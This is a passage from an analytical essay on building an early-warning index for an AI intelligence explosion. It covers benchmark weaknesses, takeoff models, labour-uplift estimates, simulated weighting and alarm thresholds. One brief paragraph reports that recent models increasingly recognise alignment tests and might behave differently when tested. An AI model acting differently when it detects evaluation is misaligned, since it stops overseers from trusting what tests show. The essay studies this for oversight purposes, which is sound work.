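One reader proposed recalculating the ECI with other curves, or scoring each model only on benchmarks older than the model. Lewis guessed that the acceleration would still appear with other curves and would be only slightly weaker with the older benchmarks. Another reader pointed out that the ECI and the time horizon have a correlation of 0.85, which suggests that they measure something real. Lewis agreed that models have some general level of ability, but a correlation doesn't establish how large the gaps between models are. A third reader asked whether the exact shape of the curve matters if every measure keeps improving.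 It often doesn't, but a trigger set at "twice the earlier pace" depends on that shape.

If Lewis's guess is right, the 2024 break is unlikely to be only an artefact, but the break's size is less certain than Epoch AI's interval suggests. Designers could avoid part of the problem by using effective compute, which has a true zero and meaningful ratios. Lewis accepts it for comparing the efficiency of algorithms, though a model with ten times the effective compute need not be ten times as capable. Anthropic uses similar terms in the example for its threshold, but METR's main public estimate relies on AECI, which has the same weakness as the ECI.

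Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI's overall progress, because people care about money and jobs directly. But these measures lag, and extrapolating them can give strange results. One reader noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing on trend, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

### Tests near their limits

Even a benchmark with an evenly spaced scale is of little use for measuring capabilities beyond its hardest tasks. In a January note, METR (2026) warned that many people overstate the precision of time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the best models of 2025 were. It adds that the tasks' topics were public, so a company could train for them, even inadvertently. In November, Kinniment and colleagues acknowledged in their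 title that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure".

In a March analysis of its statistical choices, METR (2026) showed how much the result for the best model can depend on them. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, and these changes would lower it:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on Opus 4.6's time horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only private tasks | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
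| Use another reasonable curve for success rates | Falls by up to about 35% |
| Correct for errors in the tasks' estimated lengths | Falls by perhaps 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | Falls by 10–15% |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | Falls to about 9 hours |

The change in the last row improves the model but, oddly, shortens its time horizon. This happens because METR fits a single smooth curve to each model's results. A few surprising failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, which moves the point of 50% success toward longer tasks. Removing those failures steepens the curve and moves the point back.

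These choices can decide whether a trigger fires, because they affect the newest models most. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the increase from 293 to 719 minutes implies a doubling every 1.9 months, a dramatic acceleration. With only private tasks, the doubling time is about 4.5 months, close to METR's trend since 2023. This assumes that Opus 4.5's own estimate would hardly change, as METR found for most models. Most of the difference comes from the five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are real, so neither result is clearly wrong.

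METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the statistics. Its confidence intervals already include that uncertainty, which often amounts to a factor of two in either direction. A designer should therefore test a trigger under several reasonable analyses and distrust an alarm that appears in only one of them.

### What outsiders can't see

A backtest on public data dates each model by its release, so it can underestimate how late a trigger would be. Suppose a company uses a model for three months before releasing it, and METR publishes a time horizon a month after the release. A trigger based on METR's figures would then come four months after the company started using the model. If progress were running at twelve times the old pace, those four months would contain four years of progress at the old pace. METR warns that it may measure a model some time after its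 release, and that it skips some models.

The delay has already affected an estimate, since the measured speed-up at Anthropic rose when METR included unreleased models. Companies may also get more out of the same model than outsiders do. Mowshowitz quotes a rough figure from the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who says companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders.

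This gap could still be filled, unlike the missing records of old public models. Companies know when their staff first used each model and how it scored, so they could give a government the data for a backtest that uses internal dates. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for such information.

Full access would remove the delay, but much of the doubt would remain. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were still significantly uncertain.

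### When AI leads the research

Even complete and accurate records come from years when people led AI research. A relationship between two indicators that held in those years may fail once AI leads it instead. Suppose compute is fixed. Under one simple rule, the pace of research, as a multiple of its original pace, is the square root of the labour uplift. Under another, compute shortages keep the pace below twice the original, however large the uplift.

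| Labour uplift | Pace under the square-root rule | Pace under the bottleneck rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 1.98 |

The rules differ by about 6% at an uplift of 2, far less than the error in any current measurement, but by a factor of five at an uplift of 100. An analyst could fit weights to data from the first two rows, pass every backtest and still not know which rule applied to an explosion.

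Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, applies similar reasoning to the speed-up at Anthropic. He thinks progress at about twice the old pace, without an obvious shortage of compute, rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. It doesn't rule out a bottleneck that appears later, which he had always considered more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger models, so research could slow if companies couldn't keep increasing training compute.

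Other relationships between indicators and the speed of research depend on what work people still do. According to METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. As long as people review the code, their reviewing limits how much the work speeds up as test scores rise. If AI took over the reviewing, the same score could accompany much faster research or many more undetected mistakes.

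People also still choose most research directions. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is hard to apply to these choices because it takes so long to find out whether they were good. Scores on coding and mathematics may have tracked overall progress partly because people supplied the judgement that those tests don't measure.

How models respond to being tested may also change. METR describes an examination of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something about the environment looked fake. A model that recognises a test could behave differently in it, and we couldn't predict that change from the scores of earlier models that didn't recognise tests.

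In this record, pretraining loss stopped tracking test scores between GPT-4o and o3, and people noticed because they could compare the two. Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links: how much research labour better models provide, how much that labour adds to the total research effort, and how much that effort improves the next models. Designers could watch for the next failure of this kind by measuring each link. They could then see which one had changed, though perhaps only after an explosion had begun.

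## Can simulated explosions stand in for real ones?

A simulation can fill the column that the historical record leaves empty. Designers can write a model of AI research in which explosions sometimes happen, run it thousands of times, and count how often each indicator fires beforehand. The procedure would go like this:

1. They write equations that link researchers, computing power and the quality of AI systems.
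2. They give each uncertain quantity a range, draw a value at random for every run, and let the run play out.
3. They label each run as an explosion or not, using a definition they fixed in advance.
4. They work out what each indicator would have shown, including measurement errors and reporting delays.
5. They calculate hit rates, false-alarm rates and weights as they would from real events.

Ten thousand simulated runs might contain 2,000 explosions, enough to estimate the weights very precisely for the simulated world. If the equations leave out whatever starts or stops a real explosion, those weights will be wrong for the real world, and more runs won't correct them.

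### Detecting a sudden acceleration

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) ran a limited version of this test in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Their paper presents the statistical method behind the ECI, which estimates model capability and benchmark difficulty together. To find out how soon the method would detect an acceleration, they created artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

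In the simulated data, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, which is the real rate at the frontier and roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, it began to rise two, four or eight times as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. A typical run had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. Ho and colleagues scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and threw away scores close to 0 or 100%. They used the remaining scores to estimate each model's capability, then fitted two straight lines to the estimates for the best models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steep enough compared with the first.

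With moderate noise, a simulated doubling was detected within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did, which suggests that an explosion inside one company would be harder to catch.

Surprisingly, the method detected an eightfold acceleration hardly any sooner than a doubling, even though an eightfold acceleration would bring a gain like the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 every six or seven weeks. One possible reason is that the benchmarks didn't get harder any faster, so rapidly improving models would soon have had few useful tests left.

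The method also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations without one, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a detection would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a 10% probability of acceleration to 23%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method with other evidence to flag cases for investigation. They call it ad hoc and suggest that sequential tests, which include CUSUM charts, might do better. On real benchmark data, the method estimated the April 2024 acceleration at 1.95 times, just short of the doubling they were looking for.

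A more basic limitation is that the simulated acceleration starts suddenly. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous and need other methods. By a rough calculation, capability is about 0.14 units above the old trend three months after its pace suddenly doubles. If the pace instead climbs steadily and doubles over a year, capability takes eight and a half months to get that far above the trend. Three months is therefore an optimistic delay for a gradual explosion. The simulation also leaves out the time between a company finishing a model and the public seeing its scores.

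### How takeoff models produce explosions

Ho and colleagues put the acceleration in by hand. A takeoff model tries to explain where it comes from, usually with three relationships:

- Research output depends on labour and research compute. A common form is output = labour^a × compute^(1 − a), where a is between 0 and 1.
- Software quality depends on all the research done so far: quality = (total output)^r. The exponent r is the returns parameter, the number of times software quality doubles whenever total research doubles.
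- Once AI systems can do all the research, better software means more research labour.

Forethought illustrates the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those two later doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and just over 1 month. If that pattern continued, progress would become infinite after eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether the labour force grows faster than the difficulty.

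The tipping point is r = 1. The table applies the formula to a case where the first doubling after full automation takes one month.

| Returns parameter r | Length of the first four doublings, in days | Improvement in software after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30, 41, 55, 74 | About 5 times |
| 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 8 times |
| 1.4 | 30, 25, 20, 17 | About 15 times |
| 3 | 30, 19, 12, 8 | Unlimited, according to the formula |

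In reality, r must eventually fall toward zero as software approaches physical limits. The table also shows a problem with estimating r by observation. An agency with quarterly readings could probably distinguish an r of 0.7 from an r of 1.4 after one quarter, but by then the software would already be several times better in either case.

Estimates of r from past data fall on both sides of the tipping point. Forethought cites central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for kinds of improvement that these figures miss, Forethought guesses that r is between 1 and 4 for AI software today. It lowers this guess to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of chips is fixed, because growing compute may have driven many of the past gains.

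The first equation gives a similar reduction. If compute is fixed and a is 0.55, doubling labour multiplies research output by only 2^0.55, or 1.46. Progress then keeps accelerating only if r × 0.55 is above 1, so r has to be above 1.8. However, better software also lets researchers run experiments with less compute, which has the same effect as adding compute and could bring the threshold for r back to 1. That depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Forethought is fairly hopeful that they can, because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

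A designer who draws r from between 0.5 and 2, evenly on a logarithmic scale, will get explosions in half of all runs. That share reflects the chosen range and is not evidence of how likely a real explosion is.

A simulation should also include training time. If each generation of AI takes months to train, each round of AI improving AI takes at least that long. Forethought replies that companies could spend part of each efficiency gain on speed. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and still leave a tenfold gain for building a better model. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it. The delay matters for an index because benchmark scores change only when a new model is ready, while staff survey results can change at any time.

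### How much uplift a doubling takes

Takeoff models can also convert one indicator into another. Cotra used this kind of reasoning to estimate that AI must multiply researchers' work by a factor of 4 to 9 to double the pace of progress, and by perhaps 10 to keep it doubled.

The result depends on how much of the normal growth in capability comes from algorithms rather than training compute. If algorithms provide two thirds of it, they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double overall growth, and if they provide half, 3 times as fast. Cotra's range of 2 to 3 also allows for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it. She squares that range because she sets a at 0.5.

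The required uplift then grows as easy ideas run out, at a rate that depends on r. Suppose algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and has been growing 2.5 times as fast for six months. It is now about 2.3 times as high as it would have been without the speedup, and the required uplift has grown from about 6 to about 9 if r is 4, or to about 14 if r is 2. Cotra's 10 is within this range, and she notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12. She stresses that her figure means each researcher working ten times as fast at everything, including thinking and talking. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve much less.

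Other assumptions give very different answers. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used an a of 0.55 and attributed a third of progress to training compute. With those values, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of 5.3. Redwood Research also considers an a of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible, so we recalculated the uplift needed for a doubling with each.

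| Source | Assumptions | Labour uplift needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR (Thomas Kwa) | a = 0.55, leaving out training compute | 3.5 |
| Redwood Research, recalculated | a = 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Redwood Research | a = 0.55 | 5.3 |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | A more detailed model | About 8 |
| Cotra | a = 0.5, after months of faster progress | About 10 |
| Redwood Research, recalculated | a = 0.3 | 21 |
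| Anthropic in April 2026 | Not published | About 40 |

An index designer who wants a trigger on labour uplift could justify a threshold almost anywhere between 3.5 and 20, and Anthropic might defend 40. That figure comes from Anthropic's statement that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, which was 4 in its staff survey. Redwood Research was very sceptical of this statement.

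Kwa's analysis for METR works in the other direction, estimating an uplift of about 2.8 from an eightfold rise in code. The calculation requires an assumption about how well code can replace the rest of a researcher's work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers will shift their time to other work as coding gets faster, so an eightfold rise in output implies that AI has made coding itself about 23 times as fast. If it is a good replacement, they will spend most of their time on code, and a speed-up of about 5 times is enough to produce the same rise. The two effects nearly cancel, so the estimated uplift barely changes between the two cases.

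This is an encouraging kind of result for simulation, since people who disagree about the mechanism can still agree on the number. But Kwa shows that the cancellation is best when output has risen about 7.4 times, so the agreement is partly luck. We applied his formulas to a 64-fold rise as well:

| Rise in code per researcher | Uplift if code is a poor replacement | Uplift in Kwa's basic model | Uplift if code is a good replacement |
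|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.75 | 2.83 | 2.91 |
| 64 times | 3.8 | 8 | 17 |

The elasticities of substitution are 0.5, 1 and 2. Here again, models that give similar results on today's data would make very different predictions about an explosion.

All three versions also assume that researchers divide their time in the way that helps research most. Kwa concedes that researchers may write more code because coding has become fun, and that much of this code may be barely useful. When he allowed for AI helping less with important code than unimportant code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

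Kwa's and Cotra's figures conflict less than they seem to. Kwa's describes the spring of 2026 and counts only help with coding. If AI also sped up other work by a factor of 1.3, his estimate would rise to 3.2. Code per person was also still growing quickly, from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Cotra's figure describes the autumn and assumes that AI has doubled progress. Still, if Kwa's figure was about right and uplift hadn't more than tripled by the autumn, either Cotra's equations overstate the uplift needed to double progress or AI caused less of the doubling than she assumes.

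### How the dispute over compute gets into the weights

Now suppose designers want to weight an indicator that fires when AI has raised code output eightfold. They run 1,000 simulations in which experiments need little compute, so extra code speeds up progress. They run another 1,000 in which compute is so scarce that most of the new code can't be run until chips are available. In the second set, explosions happen only when a company suddenly gets far more chips, for reasons unrelated to code output. Code output rises eightfold in half the runs of each set (the numbers are invented).

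| Simulated runs | Fired before an explosion | Fired without an explosion | Likelihood ratio | Log weight | A 10% probability rises to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute is a loose limit | 400 of 450 | 100 of 550 | 4.9 | 1.59 | 35% |
| Compute is a tight limit | 20 of 40 | 480 of 960 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Both sets together | 420 of 490 | 580 of 1,510 | 2.2 | 0.80 | 20% |

The indicator deserves a substantial weight if compute is a loose limit and none if it is a tight one, because under a tight limit code output is just as likely to rise when no explosion follows. Combining the two sets of runs gives an intermediate weight that is wrong in either case. That weight also depends on how many runs of each kind the designers chose to do, which amounts to their own opinion about compute. Whitfill and Wu's data on AI companies could support either view, so the simulated weight is in effect elicited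 from the designers.

Simulation at least shows which dispute the weight depends on, which makes it easier to look for the right evidence. If compute is a tight limit, code should grow much faster than the number of useful experiments, and capability should not speed up much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separately tracks lines of code, research experiments and the company's own version of the ECI. Such figures could show at which step gains are being lost today, but not whether a tighter bottleneck lies ahead.

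An index based on labour uplift could also miss a fast acceleration driven by compute. In one of Kwa's examples, uplift reaches 3.5 while research compute grows eightfold over two years. Research would run about five times as fast, but AI labour would account for only a doubling, so the example would only just meet a threshold that excludes growth in compute.

### A timelines model that the data surprised

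A takeoff model can be tested to some extent on the years before an explosion. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a detailed model with three stages. The podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025) lists them as automating coding, automating research taste (the ability to choose promising ideas and experiments) and the intelligence explosion. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model did, in significant part because the group had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before then.

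METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that this revision had gone in the wrong direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's estimates imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%.

In response, they kept the model and discarded the simulated runs that didn't match. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. A company reaches this milestone roughly when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than the growth in most of the matching runs.

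The same filter could update the weights of an index whenever new measurements arrive. This works well if only the model's settings were wrong. But a 4% chance leaves at most 400 of 10,000 runs, all with unusual settings, and they may match the measurements for the wrong reason. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. It is far from clear that real systems had reached that level, since METR judged that they could not yet contribute very much on their own to the most important parts of model training. If extra research compute caused much of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the filter would keep runs in which AI is too capable. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

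A second model of the same process shows how much the choice of equations can matter. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, reduces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to 8 and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, and most runs reach 300 to 3,000 times the research output by 2035. These gains don't require superhuman research taste. An index fitted to the AI Futures Project's runs would probably give a lot of weight to tests of research taste, but there would be little reason to include those tests in an index fitted to Kwa's.

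### Testing an index on more than one model

Nobody knows which model is right, so a sensible test is to fit the weights to runs from one model and try them on runs from another. In the invented example above, a designer who fitted the code indicator to the loose-compute runs would report a 35% probability of an explosion after an alarm, but in the tight-compute world the actual probability would still be 10%. An indicator that keeps a similar weight in every model is a safer choice than one with a large weight in only one model.

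Simulation is also a good way to measure detection delay. Designers can make an explosion build up over three months or three years, hold back the scores of unreleased models, and see how late each trigger fires. If a trigger fires eight months after the start of an explosion that lasts six, no choice of weights will make it useful. Simulated runs can also show which indicators tend to fire together before an explosion, which data from quiet years can't, although the result will again depend on the simulation's equations.

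Running the models more times cannot show whether any of them resembles the real world, or how likely each is to be right. Agreement between them is weaker evidence than it appears, because modellers borrow from one another. Redwood Research describes its formula as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model, Tadepalli uses that formula to explain Anthropic's acceleration, and Kwa uses it to convert uplift into research speed. If the formula is wrong about how labour and compute combine, all of these analyses will be wrong in the same direction.

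## How should weights that cannot be validated be chosen and revised?

Experts and simulations can both supply weights, but nobody can test those weights against a real intelligence explosion. Designers with several plausible sets of weights should first check how much the choice between them affects the result, because sometimes it makes very little difference.

### Equal weights

The simplest index converts every indicator to a common scale, usually standard deviations from its normal average, and adds them up with equal weights. The designers choose the indicators and decide which direction counts as a warning, but they fit nothing to past events. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared such sums with human judgement and with weights fitted by regression. These are some of the correlations between prediction and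 outcome:

| Prediction | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades at the University of Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students at the University of Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than the judges every time and better than fitted weights twice. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the data used to fit them, so they are less accurate on new cases. They did better than equal weights in the psychiatric example, where data from 861 patients were available for fitting. Even random weights did better than the judges on average, as long as each had the right sign.

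Howard Wainer gave a mathematical reason in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976). Suppose three uncorrelated indicators have ideal weights that could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, and the designer uses 0.5 for all of them. The average squared error in each weight is 1/48. The ideal weights would explain about 81% of the variation in the outcome on average, and equal weights would explain 75%. (Wainer's published formula, k/96 for k indicators, gives half this loss, but an even spread from 0.25 to 0.75 has a variance of 1/48.)

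An AI index can use Dawes's method, but with less assurance that it will work. Dawes knew the students' grades, so he could check that his variables predicted them. Nobody can check whether an AI indicator rises before an intelligence explosion, and public test scores might not rise. Equal weights make sense only for measurements of roughly similar quality, so a small staff survey like the one METR criticised shouldn't get the same weight as a careful measurement.

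### Two indices from the same six indicators

Suppose an index has six standardised indicators, and every pair has a correlation of 0.6. One designer gives each indicator a weight of 1/6. Another gives the AI-led share of research 0.4, labour uplift 0.2 and the remaining four 0.1 each.

The variance of each index is 0.4 times the sum of its squared weights, plus 0.6, which gives 0.667 for the equally weighted index and 0.696 for the unevenly weighted one. Their covariance is 0.4 times the sum of the products of matching weights, plus 0.6, which gives 0.667. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives a correlation of 0.98. If the indicators were uncorrelated, the correlation between the indexes would be 0.83.

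A correlation of 0.98 sounds like complete agreement, but alarms depend on extreme readings, where small differences matter more. If each designer sets a threshold that 5% of normal readings exceed, and the readings follow a bell curve, the two indices agree this often:

| Correlation between indicators | Correlation between indices | Share of one index's alarms that the other also raises |
|---|---|---|
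| 0.6 | 0.98 | 83% |
| 0 | 0.83 | 54% |

Counting an indicator in the wrong direction distorts an index more than uneven weights do. Reversing one of the six indicators in the equally weighted index lowers the index's correlation with the correct version to 0.94 when the indicators are correlated and to 0.67 when they aren't. Time spent debating whether an indicator's weight should be 0.2 or 0.3 would be better spent working out whether the indicator would rise or fall in an intelligence explosion.

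### Why the agreement may not last

AI indicators tend to rise together in ordinary years because they have common causes, such as a new generation of models that does better on most tests. But an intelligence explosion might begin inside one company and change only one or two measurements there.

Suppose the AI-led share jumps to four standard deviations above normal and the other five indicators stay at their averages. The uneven index reaches 1.6, which is above its threshold of 1.37. The equal index reaches only 0.67, half its threshold of 1.34. If the jump came instead in an indicator that the uneven index weights at 0.1, neither index would cross its threshold. So the weights could matter most in the situation the index is meant to detect, even if they made almost no difference for years beforehand.

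Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of its four capability metrics but not on the fourth, WeirdML. An index that weighted the four equally would mostly have reflected the acceleration. Someone who distrusted tests that developers train for might instead have given WeirdML most of the weight and concluded that little had changed.

A weighted sum can also understate the concern raised by two indicators rising together. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI's use for high-stakes decisions and defects in AI-generated research could raise significant concerns if both increased at the same time. A sum only adds the two increases, so designers who agree would need a separate rule for the combination.

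Designers could also investigate whenever a single indicator rises more than three standard deviations above normal, even if the others don't. On a bell curve, each indicator does this in about 0.13% of readings, so six indicators read quarterly would cause, on average, at most one false investigation every 31 years. Real measurements probably have more extreme values than a bell curve, and eight years of data is too little to estimate how many more. The rule is still worth using, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary investigation.

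### Stated weights and actual influence

A weight of 40% doesn't mean that an indicator determines 40% of an index. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli proposed a way to measure the difference in *Ratings and Rankings* (2013). They ask how much of the variation in an index someone could predict from one indicator alone. For a weighted sum of indicators with straight-line relationships, this is the squared correlation between the indicator and the index. The uneven index gives these results:

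| Stated weight | Influence if indicators correlate at 0.6 | Influence if they are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83% | 67% |
| 20% | 66% | 17% |
| 10% | 59% | 4% |

The figures in the middle column add up to more than 100% because correlated indicators carry much of the same information. If experts wanted the AI-led share to count four times as much as pretraining loss, its actual influence would be 1.4 times that of pretraining loss in one case and 16 times in the other.

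Units can distort an index even more if designers don't standardise the indicators. If the AI-led share typically varies by 10 percentage points and the slope of the ECI by 2 points a year, the AI-led share accounts for 96% of the variation in an equally weighted sum of their raw values.

Paruolo and colleagues applied their measure to six existing indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings. An indicator's stated importance was often very different from its actual influence on the index. In many cases, correlations in the data meant that no set of non-negative weights could have produced the influence the designers wanted.

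The designers of an AI index should publish these influences so that the experts who chose the weights can see how much each indicator actually affects the index. But they should not keep adjusting the weights until influence matches stated importance. Influence depends on how the indicators vary in ordinary years, while the weights are supposed to reflect how an alarm should change the estimated odds of an intelligence explosion.

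### Trying many weightings

Designers can run a sensitivity analysis, in which they try thousands of sets of weights and report how often the conclusion changes, instead of defending a single set. In the next table, the alarm fires when the weighted average of six indicators is more than 1.5 standard deviations above normal. Every set of weights that adds up to 100% is equally likely, and the readings are invented.

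| Situation | Six readings, in standard deviations | Equally weighted average | Share of weightings that raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything rises | 2.5, 2.3, 2.1, 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 2.05 | 100% |
| Half the indicators rise | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| One indicator jumps | 5.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 1.0 | 21% |

When all the indicators rise, the weights don't affect the result, so disputes over them don't need to be resolved. When half rise, the alarm depends entirely on the weights, and an honest report would call the result inconclusive. When only one jumps, 79% of weightings give no alarm, but that is reassuring only to someone who thinks this indicator is no more informative than the others.

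These percentages depend on which weightings the designers choose to consider, even if they choose to count all of them equally. None of the percentages is the probability of an explosion. Sampling from the weights that different experts and takeoff models support would be more informative, because it would show whether their disagreements change the result.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

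The weights help to estimate a probability, and a government still has to decide what probability justifies a response. Let C be the cost of acting when no explosion is coming, and let M be the avoidable loss from failing to act when one is. If the probability of an explosion is p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when

p × M > (1 − p) × C, or p > C/(C + M).

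| How much worse a miss is than a false alarm (M/C) | Act above this probability |
|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 5 times | 16.7% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1% |

This rule shows which disagreements about weights matter. Suppose the probability of an explosion is 2% before any alarm, the false-alarm rate is 10%, and a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm. An alarm then justifies action if its likelihood ratio is above 2.45, which requires a hit rate above about 25%. Two experts who put the hit rate at 50% and 95% don't need to resolve their disagreement, because both should act on an alarm.

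If the starting probability is 10%, it exceeds the 4.8% threshold for acting before the indicator fires, so the government should already be acting. The indicator is then useful only for deciding whether to stop. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability below 4.8% only if the hit rate is above about 60%. A government that takes a high starting probability seriously therefore needs to know much more about the hit rate to stop acting than to start.

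A single threshold also ignores how much the cost of responses varies. Extra audits are cheap, so a small probability can justify them, while shutting down experiments across an industry requires a much larger probability. M should include only the loss that the response would prevent. If acting on an alarm would prevent only half the damage, M is half as large, and the 4.8% threshold rises to 9.1%.

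The costs are hard to estimate, but people can at least argue about them openly. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) notes that the US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. That could help estimate M, although the loss from an explosion depends heavily on whether people keep control of the resulting systems. C includes the delay to AI's benefits and the risk that a less careful competitor takes the lead.

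### Rules that need fewer numbers

Agencies that don't want to estimate the probability of an explosion could set a limit on false alarms, such as one every ten years, and use the most sensitive trigger that stays within it. Or they could minimise the largest possible regret, which is how much worse a policy turns out than the one that would have been best if the agency had known what was coming.

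The table compares four policies. Costs are in units of one false alarm, a miss costs 20, and the hit rates are invented.

| Policy | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Expected cost at a 0.5% chance of an explosion | At 2% | At 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions always in force | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Loose trigger | 30% | 90% | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 2 |
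| Middle trigger | 10% | 60% | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 8 |
| Strict trigger | 2% | 25% | 0.09 | 0.32 | 1.52 | 15 |

Minimising expected loss means choosing the strict trigger if the chance of an explosion is 0.5%, the middle one at 2% and the loose one at 10%. This approach takes every relevant consideration into account, but it requires a number for each, including the hit rates, which nobody can measure.

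The budget of one false alarm in ten years always selects the middle trigger. Applying it requires only the false-alarm rate, the one quantity that can be estimated from ordinary years, and people can check afterwards whether the designers kept to it. But the budget rests on an unstated judgement about losses and probabilities. If the chance of an explosion is 10%, the expected loss from the middle trigger is almost twice that from the loose one.

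Minimising the largest regret selects permanent precautions even if the chance of an explosion is one in a million, because the rule ignores probability. Some people like the rule because they distrust every estimate of the probability. However, a rule that always selects precautions makes an index unnecessary, and the same reasoning would justify permanent precautions against any imaginable event that is terrible enough.

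A reasonable compromise is to use a false-alarm budget for a small first response, such as an investigation, and the cost rule for any major response. The investigation can produce evidence about the cause of the acceleration before anyone has to commit to a probability.

### Learning from half an event

The speed-up at Anthropic is the only real observation that might count as an event, and its cause is disputed. An analyst can count it as a fraction of an event instead of ignoring it or counting it in full. One half is defensible because even METR found much of the evidence ambiguous.

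Suppose an analyst's prior for an indicator's hit rate is Beta(2, 2), which has a mean of 50% and is equivalent to having seen two hits and two misses. If the indicator fired during the episode, the analyst adds half a hit and gets Beta(2.5, 2), with a mean of 2.5/4.5, or 56%.

| How the analyst counts the episode | Expected hit rate if the indicator fired | If it didn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 50% |
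| As half an event | 56% | 44% |
| As a full event | 60% | 40% |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, counting an episode as half a hit raises the likelihood ratio from 5 to 5.6. An alarm would then raise a 10% probability of an explosion to 38% instead of 36%. The 95% interval for the hit rate narrows only slightly, from 9–91% to 14–92%. The indicator would have to fire in all of 12 such episodes to raise the expected hit rate to 80%.

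This slow learning is appropriate. Anyone who wants the episode to count for more has to argue that the prior was too strong or that a partial episode resembles an explosion more closely than this calculation assumes. The episode gets only half weight because it is uncertain whether AI caused the speed-up and whether an indicator that detects a doubling would also detect a runaway loop. Settling the cause would remove only the first doubt.

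### Fixing the rules for revision in advance

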